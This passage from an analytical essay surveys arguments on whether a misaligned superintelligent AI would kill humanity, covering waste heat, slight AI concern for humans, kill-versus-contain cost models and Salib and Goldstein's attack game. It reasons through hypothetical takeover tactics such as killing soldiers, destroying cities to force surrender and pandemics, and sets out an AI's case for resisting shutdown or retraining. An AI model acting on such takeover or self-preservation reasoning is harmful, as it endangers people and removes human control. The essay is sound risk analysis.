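Training can still produce the wrong goal. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects this to become less common in systems that learn from very broad data. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.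 This is evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but Turner had already argued in his thesis that an AI might know what people want and still not act on it. A chat answer is therefore weak evidence about what a far more powerful agent would do if it had a laboratory.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney partly defends the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this fact often has little predictive value. If an AI has to choose between controlling a bank and controlling a laboratory, we can't say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative,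 whatever its goal. If Tarsney is right, the resource argument is of little use for predicting the behavior of today's AI agents, and more useful for one that could already defeat everyone else.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. Like Thorstad's example of the bank, this is a reason to doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent, but it doesn't show what a completely indifferent AI would do. The resource argument is strongest for a very powerful AI that has an open-ended goal and no concern for people, and we can't tell from this literature how likely anyone is to build one.

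### Why simple models cannot test the argument

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explains why a better theorem would be hard to find. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A hospital told to shorten its waiting list, for instance, might just make the list harder to join. The paper's extreme version, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction.

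They take no position on whether the claim is true. The version they study is about an AI with unlimited ability to pursue its goal, and it does not specify how much ability would be enough to kill everyone. Someone could accept this version and still think that real AI systems will never be dangerous.

Kovarik and colleagues present an argument that begins with the difficulty of stating exactly what people value. Nobody can define "happy" or "alive" in terms of fundamental physics. An AI with a slightly wrong goal could use almost anything as a resource, so it would have reason to take apart the surroundings that humans need to live. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful AI. For example, a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

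An inaccurate model can still be useful for testing an argument. For example, someone might predict that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A crude model could test this prediction, as long as the Moon moves in the model. Similarly, a model for testing Extinction-level Goodhart's Law must let an AI dismantle nearly everything, include an outcome that represents human extinction, and offer some way around restrictions. It must also treat human welfare as complicated, so a game with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" would be too simple.

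Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous proof needs a model simple enough for experts to find a nearly optimal strategy and prove that it is one. Some versions of poker are that simple, but they contain nothing like extinction. The example with the rooms and the off switch doesn't meet the requirements either, because the agent cannot take the rooms apart and there are no people in it. Experiments would be hard to use instead, since they might require building ever more powerful AI, which would create the danger being studied. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the risk, if it exists.

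The lack of a proof is not a good reason for sceptics to feel reassured, and it also means that people who expect extinction cannot claim mathematical support. Kovarik and colleagues think researchers could study parts of the question separately with simpler models. For example, they could study how much industry Earth could hold before it stopped supporting people, which requires no theory of AI goals.

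### Biomass, sunlight and waste heat

Soares wrote that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he was remembering a calculation from years earlier. His figure is roughly right for land. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), estimated that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of them would release about 1.6 × 10²² joules, nearly seven times the energy of a day's sunlight on all the world's land. Within a week, the land would receive more energy from sunlight than burning the plants would release, so an AI with longer-term plans would have more use for the land as a place to collect sunlight than for the plants as fuel.

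Human bodies are worth far less. They contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in half a minute. Soares would reply that the AI could collect both the sunlight and the bodies. That is true if collecting the bodies takes fewer resources than they yield. Still, the famous line about atoms, taken literally, describes the least important of the resources that people would lose.

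An AI-run economy that relied on solar panels on the ground would kill people by taking their land. About 27,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) of sunlight reach the world's land, so covering all of it with panels that convert a fifth of the light would produce about 5,500 TW. Humanity now uses about 20 TW. After about eight doublings of that use, the panels would cover all the land, including every field.

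Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. If an AI used nuclear fusion, or beamed down power from satellites, it would warm the planet by adding heat that Earth does not receive today. Solar panels on the ground would add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

We can estimate the warming from a few well-established numbers. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre, which comes to about 174,000 TW over the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the rest, roughly 120,000 TW. World energy use is around 600 billion billion joules a year, or 19 TW, so 20 TW is a fair round number. The power that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, which means that its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it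 has to get rid of. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvin (K), or −18 °C. The surface is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat. The new temperature would be

T = 255 K × ((120,000 + extra heat in TW) / 120,000)^(1/4)

Ten doublings would multiply 20 TW by 1,024, to about 20,500 TW. That extra heat would equal 17% of the absorbed sunlight. The fourth root of 1.17 is 1.04, so Earth would warm by 4% of 255 K, or about 10 °C.

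| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (TW) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 0.3 K |
| 8 | 5,120 | 2.7 K |
| 9 | 10,240 | 5.3 K |
| 10 | 20,480 | 10 K |
| 12 | 81,920 | 35 K |

Feedbacks would make this worse. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. Climate scientists think feedbacks multiply the direct warming from greenhouse gases by two or three. If that also held for the much larger warming here, nine doublings could warm the planet by more than 10 °C. Sherwood and Huber, in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), estimated that with 11 or 12 °C of warming, most people would live in places that sometimes became too hot and humid for a human body to cool itself. Harvests would probably fail well before that. This would cause mass death, but some people might survive near the poles. A few more doublings would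 threaten them too.

Most of the warming comes in the last two doublings. If energy use grew by 2% a year, ten doublings would take about 350 years, and people would have time to object. If robots building more robots doubled energy use every year, the planet would warm by less than 3 K in the first eight years and by about 7 K more in the next two. Nobody knows whether industry could expand that fast.

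Soares also mentions a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around the Sun. An AI that built one without leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would freeze the planet. Even a partial shell that blocked a tenth of our sunlight would cool Earth by almost 7 K before feedbacks, slightly more than the temperature difference between the last ice age and the centuries before industry. Christiano replied to Soares that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere, and the figures support this. Waste heat becomes dangerous after nine or ten doublings of today's energy use, while capturing all of the Sun's output would take about 44. An AI could avoid the heat by moving its industry into space early, but an indifferent one would do so only if that suited its plans.

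### What humans have done to other species

Humans are much more capable than other animals and mostly indifferent to them, so people on both sides of the debate use our treatment of animals as evidence. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES reported in 2019 that changes in land use had damaged nature on land and in fresh water more than anything else since 1970, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and logging. Fishing had done the most damage in the sea. In 2023 the panel found that invasive species, such as the rats that sailors brought to islands, had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

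Clearing a forest for farmland is the closest match to the resource argument, since the farmer wants the land and would be just as happy if the animals survived. Hunting animals for meat is more like harvesting people for their carbon. When rats from ships killed birds, the deaths were mostly an unforeseen side effect, because the sailors weren't thinking about the birds.

People have also exterminated some species deliberately. In the nineteenth century, Tasmanian farmers blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for killing their sheep. The government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Health workers tracked smallpox from village to village until it stopped spreading in the 1970s, and vets had eradicated the cattle disease rinderpest in the same way by 2011. All three threatened people or their livestock. Overall, the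 record suggests that an indifferent AI would do most of its damage incidentally, but might go to great lengths to eliminate anything that got in its way.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to turn comparisons like these into probabilities by asking what share of species die out because a newly capable species appears. His evidence included the loss of large animals soon after humans arrived and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. His estimates run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Averaging them another way gives 0.5%, so the result depends heavily on the method. Other comparisons, such as dangerous inventions and defective products, mostly gave lower averages. Combining all the comparisons, he got an average chance of between 0.03% and 4% that AI would cause human extinction by 2070, but expected AI to control 16 to 26% of the resources that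 humans have now. He describes the exercise as rough, but it illustrates that one species can take a great deal from another without wiping it out.

The comparison with animals might exaggerate the danger to people. Many of the species that died out lived on a single island or in one small region, while humans live almost everywhere. A large population alone is not much protection, however. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and hunting and deforestation had wiped them out by 1914. Unlike the pigeons, people can also see a threat coming and organise against it, and they decide how to train AIs.

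In another respect the comparison might be too reassuring. Humans need crops, clean water and breathable air, so they have selfish reasons to keep much of the living world alive. An AI that ran on electricity and built its own machines would not need any of it. Many people also care about wild animals and pay to protect them, which an indifferent AI would not do.

### Horses after the car

Soares uses horses to show what can happen when a species is no longer useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. As cars, trucks and tractors took over their work, owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. Horses cost money to feed, and the land that grew their oats could grow something else, so their numbers fell without anyone setting out to get rid of them.

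The horse population fell so far partly because people had bred so many horses for work. Horses owned nothing and their owners decided whether they bred, whereas people have children without an employer's permission, and many own land or can vote. Losing their jobs would not reduce the human population in the same way unless people also lost their other means of support, and an AI that took those away would be doing much more than declining to hire them.

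The horse population later recovered to around seven million, although few of those horses do farm work. Soares says it recovered because some people like having horses around.

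## Would a little concern for humans be enough to spare them?

A powerful AI might not have to care much about humans to keep them alive, just as people who kept horses after the car arrived didn't have to like them very much. If it gave human lives even a tiny weight, it would spare them as long as doing so meant giving up something it valued even less. This is the most serious objection to the claim that people would die as a side effect. People who raise it still expect an AI takeover to be very dangerous, mostly for other reasons.

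### What would it cost to spare everyone?

Christiano put numbers on the cost in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so for humanity as a whole a trillionth would be

$100,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = $100 a year

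and a billionth would be $100,000. Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than a trillionth of what they have on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well.

An AI that kept people alive would mainly lose time, because it would have to build its industry a little more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use. He gives these estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and describes as low-effort.

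A month is worth so little because of the size of the universe. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, but none beyond that. Each year of waiting shortens that limit by about one light-year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction of the volume lost is three times the fraction of the radius:

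3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion per year

A month's delay would therefore lose one part in 66 billion, which fits Greenblatt's estimate. Around 20 billion galaxies lie within the limit, so the AI would give up about a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would care about the tiny fraction or the enormous amount.

An AI that built a Dyson sphere around the Sun would also lose very little sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, less than half a billionth. Keeping only human bodies running would take far less. A person uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 0.8 TW. Even if growing their food took a hundred times as much energy, the total would be 80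 TW, about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

### Earth, shelters and uploads

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth as it is. It could leave the planet habitable and build most of its industry in space. It could also move everyone into shelters and then boil the oceans. Or it could scan people's brains, let their bodies die, and run the scans as computer programs, called uploads. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would require the AI to give up the most, and uploading people the least. The table combines his estimates, some of them from the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, with the calculation above.

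| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Probably under a year | Under 1 in 5.5 billion |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 66 billion |
| Uploads only | About two days | 1 in a trillion |

Greenblatt estimated that uploading people would use up a trillionth of the AI's resources. He did not estimate the delay, but a two-day delay would lose the AI the same share. In the comments he seemed less sure that uploads would take far fewer resources than shelters, because the AI would have to round people up in either case. He imagines the AI expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters, pausing while it gets people inside, and then resuming its expansion.

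People would regard these outcomes differently. Those living on a habitable Earth or in shelters would be disempowered but alive. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person didn't agree to it and would still object after thinking it over. One commenter suspected that many people would find uploading more frightening than dying, including religious people who expect their souls to live on. For anyone who doesn't consider an upload a living human, humanity would be extinct in a world that contained only uploads.

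The outcome also depends on what the AI cares about. If it slightly preferred the human species to exist, without caring about each person, it could keep a few thousand people alive and let the rest die. Its slight concern would then prevent extinction but not mass death.

### Where slight concern could come from

The AI might pick up some concern for humans in training. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He knows of no intelligent system that reliably doesn't care at all. Greenblatt adds that people put some weight on what other intelligent beings want, although nothing designed them to. He thinks a similar preference is reasonably likely to appear in AIs even if companies make no effort beyond what is good for business.

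A commenter replied that this generalises from one example, since humans are the only species at that level we have seen. That is a fair reason to treat the conclusion as tentative, but no second example points the other way. Christiano's argument concerns what happens when sparing a weaker species requires almost no resources, so the extinctions that humans have caused don't refute it. People spend far more than a trillionth of their income on protecting wildlife, but they still clear forests because farmland is worth much more to them than that.

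Other parties might also give the AI a reason to keep people alive. If it expected to meet aliens who valued human life, it might keep some humans to trade. It might even take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other wants and provide it, because each expects the other to reason the same way. For example, an AI might spare people because it predicts that a distant civilisation that values them is doing something the AI wants in return.

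Christiano suggests another kind of deal. People who had built AI safely could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Greenblatt accepts that most beings with the power to help would probably have better uses for their resources. But sparing people would take so few resources that it might be enough if a tiny fraction of these beings were willing to compensate the AI. He thinks trade is a somewhat bigger reason for hope than the AI's own values.

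We have no evidence about whether such trading partners exist or what they would want. One commenter thought that if an AI defeats us, we were probably always going to lose, so few versions of humanity would survive and they would have little to offer. Another pointed out that some buyers might prefer a stored copy of humanity to a living one. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but says people don't mean this when they ask why it wouldn't leave us alone. These possibilities are good reasons not to be certain of extinction, but they are a poor basis for planning.

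People themselves would probably have little success buying their survival from the AI. The economist David Ricardo did show in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, each country still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

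But Ricardo's result assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trading for Sylvania's hot dogs than from taking its land. To pay for the sunlight it uses, humanity would have to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if we could.

### Is slight concern easier to create than full alignment?

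Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he has no interest in doing so. If he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on.

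Yudkowsky aimed this comparison at people who argue that AI will leave us alone just because the solar system is so large. It is a good answer to them, but not to Christiano, who argues that the AI would have some interest in us. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, more than a thousandth of that fortune, because they cared about the cathedral. Yudkowsky himself says that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether Arnault wants to spend the money.

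Soares replies to Christiano that an AI is very unlikely to want the right thing even slightly. He argues that making an AI care a tiny bit about humans, in a way that would last as it became more capable and reflected on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky develop this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from whatever ideas appear in their training data. Humans do something similar, but Soares and Yudkowsky suspect this is a quirk related to peer pressure and our tribal past.

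They expect that even if an AI did pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort that one. They compare this to people who want to preserve nature but would happily rid it of mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. The phrase is also ambiguous. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might also hold everyone to the moral standards of the 2020s forever.

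Yudkowsky and Soares list seven ways an AI's slight concern for humans could go wrong, which they say are not predictions. These examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival, because living people remain in four of them, though confined, manipulated or cruel to one another. In the other three, humanity destroys itself, nematodes get the resources, or people continue only as uploads. Soares has said he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces us with an improved imitation.

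Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also argued that a slight preference might not lead to even a small share of the resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer an Earth with people to an empty one, but prefer a third of a galaxy to either.

Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a billionth of whatever it ends up with. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He also accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. So whether slight concern would help depends on the structure of an AI's values as well as their content, and nobody can yet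 predict either for a superintelligence.

Because sparing people would take few resources, slight preferences that are bad for them also have more influence. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or one that just doesn't like humans very much. Greenblatt responds that the first AI could destroy Earth and still use few resources to keep people alive elsewhere. He has no similar response to the second, though he thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people.

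### Impatience, races and forgotten priorities

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI could care a little about people and still let its industry kill them. In the first, the AI is impatient. The calculation with galaxies assumes that the AI values resources equally whenever it gets them. If it valued next year's resources 5% less than this year's, it would lose about 0.4% of the total value of its resources by waiting a month, over 200 million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Much less impatience would still matter. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that would lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and a discount rate of just 0.0012% a year is enough for that.

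An impatient AI would also care more about the resources people used in the meantime. If its industry on Earth ran on 10,000 TW, the 80 TW needed to feed everyone would be 0.8% of its energy. But Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the reward would come too late to interest them and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

When AIs compete, one that delays even briefly can lose a lot, even if all of them are patient. Suppose two AIs of equal size are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. When it resumes, its rival will be twice its size and might take most of the galaxies. Almost nothing would be lost overall, but the AI that paused could lose most of its share. If both cared slightly about people, they could agree to pause together, so this exception applies only if they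 can't reach or enforce an agreement. Christiano worries most about conflicts of this kind.

An AI might also care a little about humans but neglect to act on it. Every employee of a construction company might be willing to give up a few cents to save a rare orchid on a building site, yet the company could still pave over it because checking for orchids was nobody's job. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of satisfying extremely small preferences that are easy to satisfy but unrelated to their main work. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely. It would be even less likely if people could talk to the AI, since they would presumably remind it.

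### When deaths serve a purpose

Slight concern is a much weaker protection if killing people would help the AI. Let ε be the share of its resources that it would give up to keep people alive, and c the share that sparing them would cost. If people are only in the way of its industry, it will spare them when

ε > c

With c at one in 66 billion, a willingness to give up one part in a billion is plenty. Now suppose that killing everyone would raise the AI's chance of gaining and keeping control by an amount Δp, and that it would get nothing if it lost. Sparing people would then cost it that share of everything it could win, so it will spare them only when

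ε > Δp

If killing humans raised an AI's chance of success by one percentage point, the AI would have to be willing to give up a hundredth of its resources to spare them. That is more than 600 million times as much concern as it needed in the first case. Greenblatt counts anything over a thousandth as a large amount of motivation, but a thousandth would not be enough here. He concludes that extremely small amounts of motivation could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but are unlikely to do much to prevent killings that help an AI take over, or killings by an AI that wants people dead.

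For an AI vastly stronger than humanity, however, Δp might be tiny as well. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, which would still take far less than a trillionth of those resources. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to build monitoring that they could never evade. That is a good reason for an AI that doesn't care about people at all to kill them, but one that cared slightly might still post the guards. The danger is greatest while an AI is strong enough to kill most people but too weak to ignore them.

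Industrial expansion could also turn bystanders into a threat. People who saw the oceans heating up would try to stop the machines causing it, and they might refuse to enter shelters run by the same AI. If they could do serious damage, the AI would gain by killing them, and it would need far more than slight concern to hold back. To spare people at little sacrifice to itself, it would probably have to make sure they could not resist before its industry began to threaten their lives.

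## When would an AI kill people on purpose?

An AI has a reason to kill people who can fight back, even if it has no use for their land or the carbon in their bodies. It might kill them to seize power or to keep it. It might take the food and electricity people need to live because it is at war with another AI. It might also want people dead for its own satisfaction, which is the only one of these motives that involves hostility.

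### Killing to win

An AI that is trying to take over has to deal with the people who could stop it, such as soldiers and the engineers who can cut the power to its data centres. If it killed them, it would do so on purpose, because the takeover would fail if they survived. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, and that weaker AIs would probably kill more. A very capable AI might persuade governments to hand over their infrastructure, or break into every important computer at once. A less capable one might need to cause so much chaos that nobody could organise a response, which a pandemic would do.

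Christiano adds, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that a weak AI might make threats and carry them out. Suppose an AI destroys one city and threatens to destroy another every day until governments surrender. It kills the people in the first city to make the threat believable, even though they were not in its way. The AI would also have a reason to stop after a surrender, because if it kept killing people who had surrendered, nobody else would have a reason to surrender. This strategy would therefore be more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

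A failed takeover attempt could also kill a lot of people. If engineers switched off an AI a week after it released a pathogen, the pathogen would keep spreading. Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from mass deaths.

On the other hand, an AI that killed too many people might lose help it needed. Until it had enough robots, people would have to run its power stations and repair its servers. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a transitional period. The allies would be safe only while they were useful, and they might not know when the transition was about to end.

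### Killing to stay in power

An AI that had already won might still have a reason to kill people, as a means of preventing a rival. Soares argues that the survivors could build another superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them.

This is a good argument that an AI would stop people from building another AI, but a weaker one that it would kill everybody. Building a superintelligence takes huge numbers of advanced chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of them, using machines and materials from hundreds of specialised suppliers. An AI that wrecked those factories and confiscated the existing chips could set people back by decades. A farming village would be no threat to it, even if unwatched. But the survivors' descendants might eventually rebuild the factories, so the AI would have to watch them or kill them too.

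Human conquerors have faced a similar choice, and they have usually wanted submission rather than annihilation. Around 1230, some Mongols proposed clearing northern China of its people and turning the farmland into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to Ögedei Khan, calculated how much silver, silk and grain these people could pay in taxes every year, and the khan let them live. But an AI with plenty of robots might have no use for taxes. Some human rulers have also preferred extermination to submission. In the 1750s, the Qianlong emperor conquered the Dzungars of Central Asia, and when they rebelled soon afterward, he ordered his army to wipe them out. The historian Wei Yuan later estimated that Qing troops killed about 30% of them, smallpox killed 40%, and 20% fled.

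### Kill or contain?

Both the khan and the emperor had to compare the disadvantages of ruling people with the disadvantages of killing them. An AI would do better by killing people than by containing them if

C + R > K + V

C is what the AI would spend on containing people, including the resources they use, and R is the expected loss from their resistance. K is what the AI would spend on killing them, including the expected loss if the attempt fails. V is their value to the AI if they stay alive, whether because they work for it or because it cares about them. The numbers in the table are only illustrative and show each quantity as a share of everything the AI has or could gain.

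| | Weak AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Containing people (C) | 5% | 0.02 parts per billion |
| Expected loss from resistance (R) | 10% | 1 part per billion |
| Killing people (K) | 4% | 0.01 parts per billion |
| Value of people alive (V) | 1% | 0 |
| Gain from killing (C + R − K − V) | 10% | About 1 part per billion |

The weak AI has a one in ten chance of losing everything to a human uprising, so it gains a great deal by killing people. The very strong AI gains about a hundred million times less. It will still kill people if it puts no value on them, as Soares says, but it would spare them if it valued their lives at slightly more than a billionth of its resources. The weak AI would spare them only if it valued their lives at more than 11% of its resources.

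The figures for the strong AI fit what Soares's critics expect. Carl Shulman, the commenter who proposed superintelligent guards for each person, thinks running them would take little energy compared with keeping the people alive. The guards, which a weak AI would not have, could also look after people's homes and run the local infrastructure. Shulman assumes the strong AI would already have robots and computers that people could not break into, and would only need more copies of them.

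But a weaker AI is not always more dangerous. If people still ran its power stations and chip factories, V might be 30% instead of 1%, and it would keep them alive. If attacking them would start a war it had an even chance of losing, K would be at least 50%, and it would wait. So the dangerous stage, when an AI can defeat people but cannot yet ignore them, begins only once it no longer needs them. A quickly improving AI might pass through this stage in a few weeks. If people were unlikely to attack it during those weeks, it could do better by waiting until containing them was easy.

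### Why each side might strike first

Whether people would attack an AI depends partly on what they expect it to do to them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this as a game between humans and misaligned AIs of roughly human ability.

 Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong.

This argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would support the company. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would not deter it, because it already expects the company to delete it. A limited attack would not protect the AI either. If it killed only the chief executive who wanted to switch it off, many other people would still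 try to do so. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other permanently.

In the game, each side either attacks or ignores the other, and receives these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

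Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, and say that only their order matters. The order follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, attacks destroy some of what there is to gain, attacking is better than being attacked, and mutual attack destroys the most. But these assumptions don't always produce a prisoner's dilemma. If war destroyed so much that an unopposed attack was worth only 2,000, each side would prefer peace if it expected the other to keep the peace. If mutual attack left both sides with less than nothing, a side that expected an attack would do better to give in. They acknowledge that other games are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model shows how war could be rational for both sides, but it is not evidence that war is likely.

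The game is also of little use for predicting whether an AI would kill people, because Salib and Goldstein define attacks broadly. They count shutting down or retraining an AI as an attack, as well as anything an AI does to stop people from pursuing their goals. An AI could therefore attack without hurting anyone, for example by locking everyone out of their computers and weapons. The game shows why an AI might strike first, but whether it would then kill people depends on how the disadvantages of killing them compare with those of containing them.

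### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They do not think a right not to be deleted would be enough on its own. Such a right could work with the original payoffs, if people made AIs work for them but treated them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 and humans 3,500. Both would prefer this, since the AIs would get 1,000 from war and humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the AIs at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000. The AIs might also expect people to withdraw the right, since people would gain by doing so.

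A contract can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other broke the agreement. A peace treaty would not work the same way, because a successful attack might leave no courts to enforce it. Many small deals could still make peace worthwhile. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking at the start.

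This calculation ignores the possibility that later deals are worth less to the AI than earlier ones, or that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of deals required. Beyond a certain point, however, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth less than the previous one by a fraction d, an endless series of them is worth

3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d

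This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, 0.06% per deal is about 20% a year. An AI that saw a 25% chance each year that people would repeal its rights would do better to attack. An AI that made thousands of deals a day could tolerate much more uncertainty.

Even when trade is worth more than an unopposed attack, each side still has to trust the other. Let T be the total value of trade to one side, and p the chance that the other side attacks first. Trading is the better choice if

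T(1 − p) > 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p)

If T is 20,000, an AI should trade unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 94%. If T is only 5,100, a 10% chance is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

People must also have something to sell. They might, even if AIs were better at every job, because of Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Those deaths would be a foreseen side effect. Trade would therefore protect people least from the kind of AI in the resource argument, which wants as much energy as it can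 get.

Two sides can both prefer a deal to a destructive war, even if they have nothing to trade. Suppose two equal sides would destroy 20% of all resources by fighting. Each would end up with 40% on average, so both would prefer any division that gives them more than that. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98% and humans about 1%. A deal could still leave humans with up to 2%, which would be plenty to live on. The AI would gain less from a deal as its victory became more certain and less destructive, and it would gain nothing if it were sure to win without any damage.

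Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but neither side in these studies was rapidly becoming able to do without the other. Heavy trade among the European powers also failed to prevent war in 1914.

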